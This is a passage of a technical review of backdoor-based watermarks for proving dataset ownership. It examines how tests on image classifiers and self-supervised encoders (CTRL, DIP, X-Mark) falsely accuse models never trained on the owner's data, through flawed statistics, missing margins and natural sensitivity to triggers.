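*X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) reports a gap even on the other negative control, which tests the real trigger on an independent model. Its watermark for chest X-rays uses a neural network to draw a different faint pattern on each scan, and is tied to the label "No Finding". The test used 100 scans and a margin of 0.25. On an exposed classifier the gap was 0.84, and a different watermark produced no gap. But on an independent classifier the real watermark produced a gap of 0.26, slightly above the margin, with a p-value of 0.41. An earlier method, SSCL-BW, did worse, with a gap of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.058, just above the cutoff.

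Both methods pass only because of the margin. The X-Mark figures imply a standard error of about 0.028, so with the margin of 0.2 that Li, Zhu and colleagues used, the p-value would have been about 0.02 and the owner would have accused an innocent developer. For SSCL-BW, the same gap and scatter over 200 scans instead of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.01 even with the 0.25 margin.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their patterns look like features that classifiers learn from X-rays anyway. This is likely, because they train the network that draws the patterns against an ordinary classifier, and reward the network when that classifier labels a marked scan of a sick patient "No Finding". The patterns will probably fool other ordinary classifiers to some extent too, as happened with BLTO's generated triggers for encoders. The different-trigger control can't detect this fault, because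 it never involves an independent model.

### Tying the trigger to a spread of answers

*Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark called DIP that ties the trigger to several labels in fixed proportions. The owner adds the trigger to 1% of the images and relabels them, for example a fifth as class 4 and the rest as class 5. A classifier trained on this data should assign about 20% of triggered images to class 4 and 80% to class 5.

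The design is used mainly because each answer then gives two kinds of evidence. The owner checks whether the answers fall in the chosen classes and whether they are split in the chosen proportions. The second check can work when the watermark is too weak for the first. In tests of DIP on GPT-2, a text generator, the first check failed in every case, but the second had p-values of about 0.01 or less.

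A watermark that produces a spread of answers is also harder to remove, because many cleaning tools look for a trigger that always leads to the same output. It should reduce false accusations too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an innocent but inaccurate model may give scattered wrong answers on marked images, which looks like the effect of an untargeted watermark. But nothing in its training would make it split its answers 20 to 80 between two classes that the owner picked in advance.

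In the image experiments, DIP's p-values were at least 0.99 in both negative controls and below 0.05 for exposed models, except for some where the trigger was a subtle warping of the image. DIP missed these models, with p-values of 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The owner keeps the smaller of the two p-values, so an innocent developer is more likely to be accused than the cutoff suggests. If each check had a 5% chance of a false accusation, the pair could have a chance of up to 10%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxes the threshold, but respond that they saw no false accusations. Halving the cutoff for each check would be a simple fix.

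### The test for encoders

All of these tests use labels, which an encoder does not return. Xie and colleagues therefore test whether the trigger makes embeddings more alike. They describe the comparison only in outline, but an owner could carry it out like this:

1. Pick a set of clean images, say 100, and make a triggered copy of each.
2. Send all 200 to the suspect encoder and collect the embeddings.
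3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of clean images, and average the results.
4. Do the same for every pair of triggered images.
5. Test whether the triggered average is significantly higher.

For $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average similarity within a group is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big)$$

and the owner compares $\bar{S}$ for the triggered copies with $\bar{S}$ for the clean ones. Dai and colleagues later used a related measure, which compares how densely the triggered and clean embeddings cluster.

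Xie and colleagues conclude that an encoder is exposed if the p-value is below 0.05, and they state no margin. The null hypothesis is then that the trigger does not make embeddings more alike, so any statistically significant rise in similarity counts as evidence of exposure. For the untargeted watermark, the different-trigger control failed most badly at a margin of zero.

The missing margin matters more when the test compares pairs, because 100 images give 4,950 pairs. Suppose the change in similarity caused by the trigger has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs. A t-test that treats the pairs as independent then gives a p-value of about 0.02 if average similarity rises from 0.200 to 0.203. The pairs are not independent, since each image appears in 99 of them, so the t-test also overstates the owner's evidence.

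Xie and colleagues tested two of the three scenarios, running the real trigger on exposed encoders and on independent ones, and some of the independent ones failed. They report no test of a different trigger on an exposed encoder, so we can't tell whether such an encoder reacts specifically to the planted ripple or would draw images together for any similar ripple.

This control would also be the easiest for an owner to use in a real dispute, because the owner can test a different trigger directly on the suspect, whatever its training history. Testing the real trigger on known exposed and independent encoders requires the owner to train or obtain those encoders first. If the different trigger raises similarity as much as the real one does, the owner has no evidence that the suspect learned the watermark.

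### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

A p-value applies to a single suspect encoder. Researchers evaluate the test itself by running it on many encoders whose training history they know. Sensitivity is the share of exposed encoders that the test flags, and specificity is the share of independent encoders that it does not flag. The false accusation rate is one minus the specificity.

Sensitivity is calculated over encoders, whereas the success rates reported in papers on triggers are calculated over images. A test could have a sensitivity of 100% with a trigger that works on half of the images, or a specificity of zero with a trigger that works on all of them.

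Xie and colleagues' results for EncoderMI, an existing membership-inference test, show why both measures are necessary. On CIFAR-10, its sensitivity was 0.8 but its specificity was only 0.2. It flagged 80% of the exposed encoders and 80% of the independent ones, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cutoff, but a third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false accusations as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed encoder gets a stronger result than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUROC of 1 means the test ranks every exposed encoder above every independent one, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

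A test can rank encoders well and still accuse everyone. Suppose that eight encoders have these p-values:

| Exposed encoders | Independent encoders |
|---|---|
| $10^{-90}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{-60}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-30}$ | 0.002 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.03 |

There are 16 ways to pair an exposed encoder with an independent one, and the exposed encoder has the smaller p-value in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. But all eight p-values are below 0.05. At different cutoffs, the same eight encoders give very different scores:

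| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100% | 75% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 75% | 100% |

A stricter cutoff fixes this test, but the owner can only find the right one by testing encoders whose training history is known. That cutoff also won't work for a test with more images, because p-values shrink as the number of images grows. A paper that reports only the AUROC therefore leaves out how often its test would accuse an innocent developer at the cutoff it uses. Xie and colleagues report all three measures for tests that plant nothing, but only p-values for the watermark.

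If a test clears all 20 independent encoders in an experiment, its measured specificity is 100%, but a test that accuses 14% of such encoders would still have a 5% chance of clearing all 20. Only testing more independent encoders reduces this uncertainty; sending more images to each one does not.

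## How often does the test accuse encoders trained on other data?

Xie and colleagues tried CTRL as a watermark in both of their 2025 studies. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the watermark test accused half of the independent encoders in their study of contrastive pre-training and all of them in their study of masked models. They were not trying to build a good watermark, and used CTRL only as a baseline for their own proposed tests, which plant nothing in the data.

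### Contrastive encoders

For the contrastive study, Xie and colleagues made CIFAR-10 the protected dataset and planted the CTRL trigger in a small part of it. They pre-trained six encoders on it, one for each combination of three training methods and two network designs, VGG16 and ResNet-18. They also pre-trained the same six types on each of three other datasets, which gave them 18 independent encoders. Then they ran the similarity test on every encoder. These are the p-values, each an average of three trials, with false accusations in bold:

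| Encoder | CIFAR-10 (exposed) | ImageWoof | ImageNette | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, VGG16 | $10^{-317}$ | **$10^{-49}$** | **$10^{-6}$** | **$10^{-4}$** |
| SimCLR, ResNet-18 | $10^{-287}$ | 0.19 | **0.04** | **$10^{-6}$** |
| BYOL, VGG16 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.57 | **0.02** |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0 | **0.04** | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| SimSiam, VGG16 | $10^{-19}$ | **$10^{-4}$** | **$10^{-8}$** | 0.17 |
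| SimSiam, ResNet-18 | $10^{-290}$ | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

A p-value of 0 here means a number too small for the computer to store. The test flagged all six exposed encoders, a sensitivity of 100%, and 9 of the 18 independent ones, a specificity of 50%. Xie and colleagues give no totals for this table, so these figures come from counting its entries. Their own method made no mistakes on the same types of encoder.

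Chance does not explain the nine false accusations. If the trigger made no difference to an encoder and the three trials were independent, the average of the three p-values would fall below 0.05 for only about one encoder in 1,800. The p-values for the encoders that the test cleared are also lower than expected. Without any effect, about half of these 18 p-values should be above 0.5, but only two are. The trigger seems to make embeddings slightly more alike in most encoders, including ones that never trained on it. The next section explains why.

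The training data made no visible difference, with three false accusations each against encoders trained on SVHN, ImageNette and ImageWoof. Of the nine, six were against VGG16 encoders and five were against SimCLR encoders. Some types of encoder may react more strongly to the ripple, but each cell of the table is a single combination, so the pattern could easily change with more encoders.

These encoders should have been easy to recognise as independent, because none was trained on data much like CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues tested their own method on the harder case, encoders pre-trained on the other half of CIFAR-10, but they report no such test of the watermark.

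That control would also have helped explain the detections. Unlike the independent encoders, the exposed ones trained on both the trigger and CIFAR-10. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 may spread the clean images further apart, which leaves more room for a trigger to pull them together. Without an encoder trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 images, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the trigger. Familiarity with CIFAR-10 alone seems very unlikely to produce p-values near $10^{-300}$, but it could account for some of the difference.

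### What a stricter cutoff would change

Most of the false accusations have much larger p-values than the detections, so a stricter cutoff helps a lot:

| Cutoff | Exposed encoders flagged (of 6) | Independent encoders flagged (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 6 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 6 | 4 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 6 | 1 |
| $10^{-50}$ | 5 | 0 |

No cutoff classifies every encoder correctly. The weakest detection is $10^{-19}$, for the SimSiam encoder with VGG16, and the strongest false accusation is $10^{-49}$, for the SimCLR encoder trained on dogs. A cutoff strict enough to clear the SimCLR encoder would therefore miss the SimSiam one.

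That is the only one of the 108 possible pairs of an exposed and an independent encoder in the wrong order. In the other 107, the exposed encoder has the smaller p-value, so the AUROC is 0.99. Despite this nearly perfect ranking, an owner who followed the stated rule would have accused half of the innocent developers.

The overlap disappears if we compare only encoders of the same type. In every row of the table, the exposed encoder has the smallest of the four p-values. If the test could not detect exposure, that would happen by chance about once in 4,096 times. So the test responds to a real difference between these encoders, but the right cutoff depends on the type. It has to lie between $10^{-49}$ and $10^{-317}$ for SimCLR with VGG16, and between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-19}$ for SimSiam with VGG16, so no single cutoff works for both. An owner who knew the suspect's design and training method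 could train a few reference encoders and choose a cutoff to match, but Xie and colleagues assume that the owner knows neither.

Another problem with adopting $10^{-10}$ as a rule is that it was chosen after seeing the results and depends on how many measurements went into the test. Xie and colleagues do not report that number, but it must have been large. With only 100 separate measurements, a t-test could reach $10^{-317}$ only if the average difference were over a thousand times the scatter, which is not believable. They probably used thousands of images or counted every pair of images as a measurement.

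We can get a rough idea of the underlying effects by assuming 100 images and 4,950 pairs, with each pair compared with and without the trigger and treated as independent. The p-values then correspond to these average rises in similarity, in units of the standard deviation across pairs:

| p-value | Where it occurs | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-317}$ | Exposed, SimCLR with VGG16 | 0.58 |
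| $10^{-49}$ | Independent, SimCLR with VGG16 (dogs) | 0.21 |
| $10^{-19}$ | Exposed, SimSiam with VGG16 | 0.13 |
| 0.04 | Independent, two encoders | 0.02 |

The true sizes depend on the real number of images, but the comparison is still useful. A p-value of 0.04 would reflect a tiny effect, and requiring a minimum rise would clear those two encoders. The dog encoder's reaction, however, is more than a third as large as that of the exposed encoder of the same type. It is also larger than the exposed SimSiam encoder's reaction, so, as with a cutoff, any minimum that cleared the dog encoder would also clear the exposed SimSiam encoder.

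### Masked models

In the study of masked models, Xie and colleagues pre-trained encoders on two random subsets of ImageNet, ImageNet-50 (50 classes, 63,323 images) and ImageNet-100 (100 classes, 126,532 images). On each subset they used three masked-modelling methods, MAE, CAE and iBOT. The encoders were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, in a base and a large size.

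Another experiment keeps the suspect encoder the same and varies the protected dataset, the reverse of the contrastive study. The protected dataset is either the ImageNet subset that the encoder trained on or one of three unrelated collections: Food101 (pictures of dishes), COCO (everyday scenes with labelled objects) and Places365 (types of location). An accusation is correct only if the protected dataset is the ImageNet subset.

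The results for MAE and iBOT are identical, so the table gives them once:

| Encoder | Own ImageNet subset | Food101 | COCO | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-50** | | | | |
| MAE and iBOT, base | $10^{-155}$ | $10^{-113}$ | $10^{-134}$ | $10^{-140}$ |
| MAE and iBOT, large | $10^{-160}$ | $10^{-122}$ | $10^{-140}$ | $10^{-152}$ |
| CAE, base | $10^{-284}$ | $10^{-148}$ | $10^{-246}$ | $10^{-255}$ |
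| CAE, large | $10^{-199}$ | $10^{-148}$ | $10^{-171}$ | $10^{-151}$ |
| **ImageNet-100** | | | | |
| MAE and iBOT, base | $10^{-150}$ | $10^{-113}$ | $10^{-134}$ | $10^{-140}$ |
| MAE and iBOT, large | $10^{-158}$ | $10^{-122}$ | $10^{-140}$ | $10^{-152}$ |
| CAE, base | $10^{-236}$ | $10^{-129}$ | $10^{-225}$ | $10^{-235}$ |
| CAE, large | $10^{-173}$ | $10^{-120}$ | $10^{-165}$ | $10^{-144}$ |

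Every p-value is far below 0.05, so the test flagged every encoder as trained on every dataset, whether or not it had been. Xie and colleagues therefore report a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.00 on both subsets.

The cutoffs that worked for contrastive encoders do not work for masked ones. A cutoff of $10^{-50}$ avoided false accusations against all 18 independent contrastive encoders, but even with a cutoff of $10^{-100}$, the owner would accuse every masked one. To avoid every false accusation on ImageNet-50, the owner would need a cutoff below $10^{-255}$, which would leave only one of the six correct accusations. On ImageNet-100, the one correct accusation that would remain has a p-value of $10^{-236}$, close to a false accusation at $10^{-235}$.

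Xie and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.50 on both subsets, but based on their detailed p-values it should be about 0.87 on ImageNet-50 and 0.83 on ImageNet-100. Each subset has 6 correct accusations and 18 false ones. Of the 108 possible pairs of one correct and one false accusation, the correct one has the smaller p-value in 94 on ImageNet-50 and 90 on ImageNet-100. They may have calculated the AUROC from the yes-or-no verdicts, which were all yes, or from one minus the p-value, which a computer rounds to exactly 1 when the p-value is this small. Either method would tie every pair and produce an AUROC of 0.50.

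The correct accusations come from tests on ImageNet pictures and the false ones from tests on food, scenes and places, so the higher figure does not mean that the watermark worked better than Xie and colleagues thought. An encoder trained on ImageNet may react more to a ripple on ImageNet pictures for reasons unrelated to the watermark. To rule this out, they would have needed to run the ImageNet-50 test on an encoder trained on other data, as they did with CIFAR-10 in the contrastive study.

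### Did any masked encoder learn the trigger?

A table of running times in the supplement to the masked-model paper includes p-values that cast doubt on the correct accusations. The suspect is a base-sized MAE encoder pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The CTRL test gave a p-value of $10^{-150}$ when ImageNet-1K was the protected dataset and $10^{-140}$ when Places365 was. By the study's rules, the first result is a correct detection and the second is a false accusation.

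But the same supplement states that all of the ImageNet-1K models came from official repositories or a public model library. Other researchers trained those models on ordinary ImageNet images, which do not contain the trigger. If the suspect in the timing table was one of them, it was not trained on watermarked data, and its "correct" detection is also a false accusation. Xie and colleagues do not say this, and they could have trained a separate watermarked encoder for the table, but that seems unlikely because it would mean pre-training on more than a million images just to time a baseline.

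The larger table has a similar problem. CTRL always uses the same ripple, so an owner who watermarks Food101 and an owner who watermarks ImageNet-50 plant the same trigger. Xie and colleagues describe one suspect per row, tested against all four datasets. If that encoder trained on watermarked ImageNet images, it had learned the ripple, and its reaction to rippled food pictures doesn't show how a clean model reacts. If it trained on unmarked images, none of the accusations in the ImageNet column came from detecting a watermark.

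The experiment makes sense only if each row has two encoders, one trained on watermarked ImageNet images and one on clean ones. Xie and colleagues do not mention such pairs, though they assume the independent models were clean when explaining the failure. The contrastive study avoids this problem because its independent encoders were trained on entirely different datasets.

The repeated numbers make it more likely that the results came from one clean encoder. For the base-sized MAE encoder, the p-values for Food101, COCO and Places365 are the same whether it is listed as trained on ImageNet-50 or ImageNet-100, and the two values in the timing table match the ImageNet-100 row exactly. We would expect this if all these numbers came from a single encoder, such as the public ImageNet-1K release. The three outside datasets would then give the same results each time, and only the ImageNet column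 would change with the choice of test images. Someone could also have copied the numbers between tables by mistake. The CAE rows differ between the two subsets, so this suspicion applies only to MAE and iBOT.

Independent experiments give reason to doubt that these encoders learn the CTRL watermark. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, a patch trigger had very little effect on a masked autoencoder. Contrastive training should suit CTRL better, but when Dai and colleagues planted it in ImageNet-100 and pre-trained encoders with four contrastive methods, its success rate stayed close to chance. Success rate is a cruder measure than a comparison of similarities, so a weak watermark could still be present. But p-values like $10^{-155}$ are not evidence of one, because unrelated datasets produce p-values like $10^{-140}$.

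If none of the masked encoders had learned the trigger, the study would provide no information about sensitivity, and all 24 accusations on each subset would be false. The paper's main conclusion, that the test accuses encoders that never trained on the owner's data, would still hold.

### How solid the numbers are

The two studies contain fewer separate results than their tables suggest. The masked study reports 36 false accusations across the two subsets, but they come from at most 12 encoders, each tested against three outside datasets. Counting identical rows once leaves only 18 different results. MAE and iBOT train encoders differently, so they are very unlikely to produce the same exponent in all 16 places by coincidence. The results for PartCrop, another baseline in the study, are also nearly identical for MAE and iBOT, while those for the researchers' own method differ. The researchers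 may have run the baselines on the same encoder twice.

Both studies show other signs of careless reporting. The masked study's summary gives PartCrop a specificity of 0.22 on ImageNet-50, but by its detailed p-values, 15 of 18 independent results are cleared, a specificity of 0.83. In the contrastive study, Xie and colleagues print the same 120 p-values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, although their summary gives the two datasets different scores. None of this involves the contrastive study's CTRL table, whose numbers vary believably and do not recur elsewhere. That table is therefore the better evidence, even though its 50% specificity looks less dramatic than zero.

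With only eighteen encoders, the true rate of false accusations could be anywhere from about 26% to 74%, even if each encoder had the same independent chance of being accused. The encoders share training datasets and designs, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study is good evidence that the rate is far above 5%, but not that it is 50%.

The evidence on detection is just as narrow. Xie and colleagues also tested their own method on encoders trained with MoCo v3 and DINO, but left both out of the comparison with CTRL. Dai and colleagues found that CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, a predecessor of MoCo v3, was about 10%, the same as guessing. The 100% sensitivity on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam may therefore not extend to other common training methods.

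Xie and colleagues also had no reason to make the baseline as good as possible. They do not give the trigger's strength, the share of images they marked or the number of test images in either paper. The strength probably matters most, because with a weaker trigger the test might have accused fewer innocent encoders and missed more exposed ones. They report no comparison of different strengths.

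## Why does an encoder that never saw the dataset react to its trigger?

A trigger adds the same pattern to every marked picture. In their study of masked models, Xie and colleagues argue that this shared pattern makes any encoder represent marked pictures more similarly, even if it trained only on unmarked data. They use this to explain why the CTRL test flagged every encoder as trained on the marked dataset. They do not test the explanation, but it follows from CTRL's blending formula under some assumptions, and most measurements of clean encoders agree with it.

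### A shared pattern makes different pictures more alike

Take an encoder that has never trained on the trigger. Let $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ be its embeddings of two clean pictures, say a frog and a ship, with similarity $s$. Let $f(r)$ be its embedding of the trigger alone, and scale all three to length 1. Under the formula from Li, Pang and colleagues, adding the trigger gives

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r), \qquad f(y_*) = (1-\alpha)f(y) + \alpha f(r)$$

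Now assume that the trigger has nothing to do with the content of either picture, so that $f(r)$ is at right angles to both. Multiplying the two blends then leaves $(1-\alpha)^2 s$ from the pictures and $\alpha^2$ from the trigger matching itself. Each blend has a squared length of $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2$, and cosine similarity divides by that:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_*), f(y_*)\big) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 s + \alpha^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2}$$

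If $s = 0.20$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the top is 0.168 and the bottom is 0.68, so the similarity rises from 0.200 to about 0.247 with no training on the trigger. The rise is always

$$\frac{\alpha^2(1-s)}{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}$$

which is above zero whenever the trigger has any share in the embedding and the clean pictures are not already identical to the encoder. For a faint trigger it is roughly $\alpha^2(1-s)$, so doubling the trigger's share about quadruples the rise. An owner who strengthens the trigger for testing, as CTRL's designers do, therefore also strengthens the reaction of innocent encoders.

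Dai and colleagues justify the similarity test by noting that an encoder maps marked inputs close together because "they share the same trigger-induced perturbation". This is equally true of an encoder that never trained on the watermark.

### Where the derivation can fail

Li, Pang and colleagues note that the blending formula holds only approximately. A real encoder might also move each picture in a direction of its own, the frog one way and the ship another. Let $c$ be the length of the shift that all triggered pictures share and $e$ the length of each picture's individual shift, with all of these directions unrelated. The similarity of two triggered pictures is then

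$$\frac{s + c^2}{1 + c^2 + e^2}$$

which is higher than $s$ only if $c^2(1-s) > s\,e^2$. When $s$ is 0.2, the individual shifts have to be less than twice as long as the shared one. When $s$ is 0.5, they have to be shorter than the shared one. Otherwise the trigger pushes the pictures apart.

The right angle between trigger and pictures is also an assumption. Suppose instead that $f(r)$ has a similarity of $b$ with every picture. The rise becomes

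$$\frac{(1-s)\big[\alpha^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)b\big]}{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)b}$$

With the same $s$ and $\alpha$ as before, similarity rises by 0.081 instead of 0.047 when $b = 0.1$, does not change when $b = -0.125$, and falls when $b$ is lower still. The derivation therefore shows that a rise is likely for an independent encoder, but not guaranteed.

### How clean encoders respond in practice

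Dai and colleagues measured the change in similarity in encoders that had trained on other data. They used the four triggers described earlier that plant a watermark without labels: SSL-Backdoor's patch, CTRL's ripple, BLTO's generated pattern and the patch from Noisy Alignment, the collage method. They protected CIFAR-10 in one round and ImageNet-100 in another. In each round, they tested each trigger on 12 independent encoders, trained with four contrastive methods on three other datasets.

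| Trigger | Protected dataset | Encoders where similarity rose | Lowest and highest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 12 of 12 | 0.022, 0.055 | 0.034 |
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 12 of 12 | 0.0001, 0.004 | 0.002 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 11 of 12 | −0.00005, 0.011 | 0.003 |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 3 of 12 | −0.002, 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 12 of 12 | 0.008, 0.044 | 0.022 |
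| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 12 of 12 | 0.012, 0.119 | 0.065 |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 9 of 12 | −0.030, 0.103 | 0.028 |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 12 of 12 | 0.002, 0.047 | 0.023 |

Similarity rose in 83 of the 96 cases. Dai and colleagues probably tested the same 16 or so encoders against several triggers, so the cases are not independent, but the direction is clear enough. Xie and colleagues' explanation is right for most combinations.

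CTRL on ImageNet-100 is the exception. Its ripple made clean encoders' embeddings slightly less alike in nine of twelve cases. Dai and colleagues think the ripple is spread too thinly over a 224-pixel-wide picture for an encoder to learn. If so, it would also cause very little shared shift in a clean encoder, and the individual shifts could easily outweigh the shared one. Scale had a similar effect on the SSL-Backdoor patch. Because the patch has a fixed size, the fraction of the picture it covers is 49 times smaller at 224 pixels than at 32, and the average reaction fell by a factor of 16.

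If clean similarity is 0.2, the average rise for the patch on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.17, and the average rise for CTRL's ripple corresponds to about 0.06. So the worked example above is realistic for a visible patch on small pictures but overstates the effect of the ripple, at least for these encoders.

Clean encoders can react like this and still classify triggered pictures normally. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied CLIP, which trains on images paired with captions, and found that the chance of two pictures getting the same label grows exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. Ordinary pairs had a similarity near 0.1, and pairs carrying a learned trigger had 0.78. A rise of a few hundredths is tiny on that scale, so clean encoders could react to the trigger and still score at the level of guessing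 in the original CTRL experiments.

Carlini and Terzis also have some evidence that a trigger can be easy to learn without causing much reaction in clean encoders. Their patch covered less than 1% of the picture. When they marked only 75 of 3 million training images and placed the patch at random, the encoder did not learn it, and pairs of patched pictures were hardly more alike than clean pairs. Marking 300 images was enough to produce the similarity of 0.78. However, they measured the reaction in units of about 0.14, so "nearly zero" could easily include a rise of 0.01, which is as large as any reaction to CTRL's ripple in the CIFAR-10 round of the table.

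### What makes the reaction larger or smaller

In the formula, the encoder's reaction depends on the trigger's share of the embedding and the room left by the clean similarity $s$. Both depend on the encoder's training method and data.

The average rise for CTRL on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the encoder's training data. It was 0.0077 for encoders trained on STL-10, whose classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's, but 0.0014 for those trained on ImageNet-100 and 0.0008 for those trained on ImageNette. An encoder trained on similar objects probably spreads CIFAR-10 pictures further apart, which lowers $s$ and leaves more room for a rise. But this alone would explain a fivefold difference only if $1-s$ were five times larger for one encoder than for the other, so $\alpha$ probably differs too. Developers whose data resembles the owner's seem to be at greater risk of a false accusation from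 CTRL's ripple.

The effect of the training method depends on the trigger. Among the four methods, encoders trained with MoCo v2 reacted least to the SSL-Backdoor patch in all six comparisons, but most to CTRL's ripple in two of the three CIFAR-10 comparisons. So an owner can't assume that some training methods are safe to test and others risky.

Network design probably matters because some networks discard fine detail earlier than others. VGG16 encoders accounted for six of the nine false accusations in Xie and colleagues' contrastive study. VGG16 begins with small filters at full resolution, whereas the standard ResNet-18 shrinks the picture fourfold in each direction in its first layers, which should weaken a ripple that repeats every two to four pixels.

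This also weakens the comparison in that study. Xie and colleagues write that they removed the early shrinking from ResNet-18 when training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but mention no such change for other datasets. If they made none, the exposed ResNet-18 encoders could register fine ripples better than the independent ones, regardless of the watermark. The VGG16 results do not have this problem.

The strongest false accusation in the contrastive study, against the VGG16 encoder that SimCLR trained on dog images, is still hard to explain. The test cleared both the ResNet-18 encoder that SimCLR trained on the same images and the VGG16 encoder that BYOL trained on them, so the architecture, the training method and the data can't explain the result on their own. Some of it may be due to chance in a single training run.

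Masked models seem to react more strongly than contrastive ones, judging by p-values such as $10^{-113}$ for datasets they never trained on. One likely reason is that contrastive training makes an encoder give recoloured copies of a picture the same embedding, which should weaken its response to a ripple that exists only in the colour channels. A masked model has to predict hidden patches, so fine colour texture stays useful to it. This explanation is a guess, and the p-values don't settle it because they also depend on the spread of similarities and the number of images.

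### Natural triggers in clean models

Research on classifiers has found much stronger reactions in models that nobody attacked. A pattern that acts like a planted trigger in a normally trained model is called a natural backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural versions of 20 types of planted backdoor in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315, about 5.6 per model, covering most of the 20 types. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

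These results do not show that a trigger chosen in advance will match a natural backdoor. Tao and colleagues searched each model for patterns that worked on it, whereas a dataset owner fixes the pattern before the suspect model is trained. CTRL's ripple did not come from such a search. BLTO's trigger was optimised, which is closer to a search of that kind. Many encoders may well already be sensitive to it, and it caused the largest average reaction in the table above.

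*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) describes a scanner that adjusts a trigger until clean pictures carrying it have highly similar embeddings. The scanner can use a small part of the pre-training data or a different dataset. It is meant to find planted backdoors, but the ownership test treats the same similarity it optimises as evidence. Someone who ran this search on a suspect encoder and then chose the resulting trigger as a "watermark" could produce a high similarity even if the encoder never trained on it, so it matters when and how the owner chose the trigger.

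The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, lists false positives caused by natural vulnerabilities as a primary concern. It hypothesises that a detector's false positive rate rises with the number of such vulnerabilities in clean models. The ownership test can make the same error, because an encoder that is naturally sensitive to fine ripples looks like one that learned that sensitivity from the owner's data.

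### The missing premise in the accusation

The similarity test measures whether triggered pictures are more alike than clean ones to this encoder. The owner wants to know whether the developer trained it on the owner's data. To get from one to the other, the owner has to argue like this:

1. Triggered pictures are more alike than clean ones to the suspect encoder.
2. Triggered pictures are not more alike than clean ones to an encoder that trained on other data.
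3. Therefore the suspect trained on the watermarked data.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a small p-value is good evidence that the suspect reacts to the trigger. But the premise that encoders never trained on the dataset don't react to it is false. It failed for 83 of the 96 combinations in Dai and colleagues' measurements. The p-value has no bearing on that premise, because the test involves only the suspect.

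It doesn't help to add that exposed encoders reliably react to the trigger, because innocent ones may react too.

Dai and colleagues build the same step into their definitions. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect trained on other data, but they write it as a rise in similarity at or below a threshold $\tau$, treating the two as equivalent. A threshold above zero makes the step much safer, because the owner only has to claim that innocent encoders stay below $\tau$. That claim still needs support from measurements on innocent encoders. The test that Xie and colleagues propose instead of CTRL includes a comparison with an encoder trained on other data, but their CTRL test does not.

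### Why the p-values are so small

The false premise explains why the test accuses innocent developers, but it doesn't explain p-values like $10^{-49}$, which come mostly from the large number of comparisons a similarity test can make.

Suppose the owner sends 1,000 pictures with and without the trigger. They form 499,500 pairs. Suppose also that similarity rises by 0.047, as in the worked example, and varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15. These numbers are only illustrative, though the spread is close to the 0.14 that Carlini and Terzis's figures imply for CLIP. A t-test that compares two groups of $N$ similarities gives

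$$t = \frac{0.047}{0.15\sqrt{2/N}}$$

Using all the pairs gives a $t$ of about 157 and a p-value with more than 5,000 zeros after the decimal point, which ordinary software prints as 0. Using 1,000 independent comparisons gives a $t$ of about 7 and a p-value of around $10^{-12}$.

The larger figure is wrong because, as before, the pairs are not independent. One odd picture, such as a nearly blank sky, shifts 999 similarities. The size of the error depends on how much of the variation comes from individual pictures. If each of the two pictures in a pair accounts for a tenth of the variance, the 499,500 pairs hold about as much information as 2,500 independent ones.

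Correcting this would make the p-values more believable, but a value of $10^{-12}$ would still accuse the innocent developer. The rise is real. The table shows roughly how much data it takes before the test would typically accuse an independent encoder at the 0.05 cutoff, with the same clean similarity of 0.2 and the same spread of 0.15:

| Trigger's share $\alpha$ | Rise in similarity | Pictures needed, if the test treats all pairs as independent | Independent comparisons needed |
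|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 12 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 225 | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00008 | 6,000 | 18 million |

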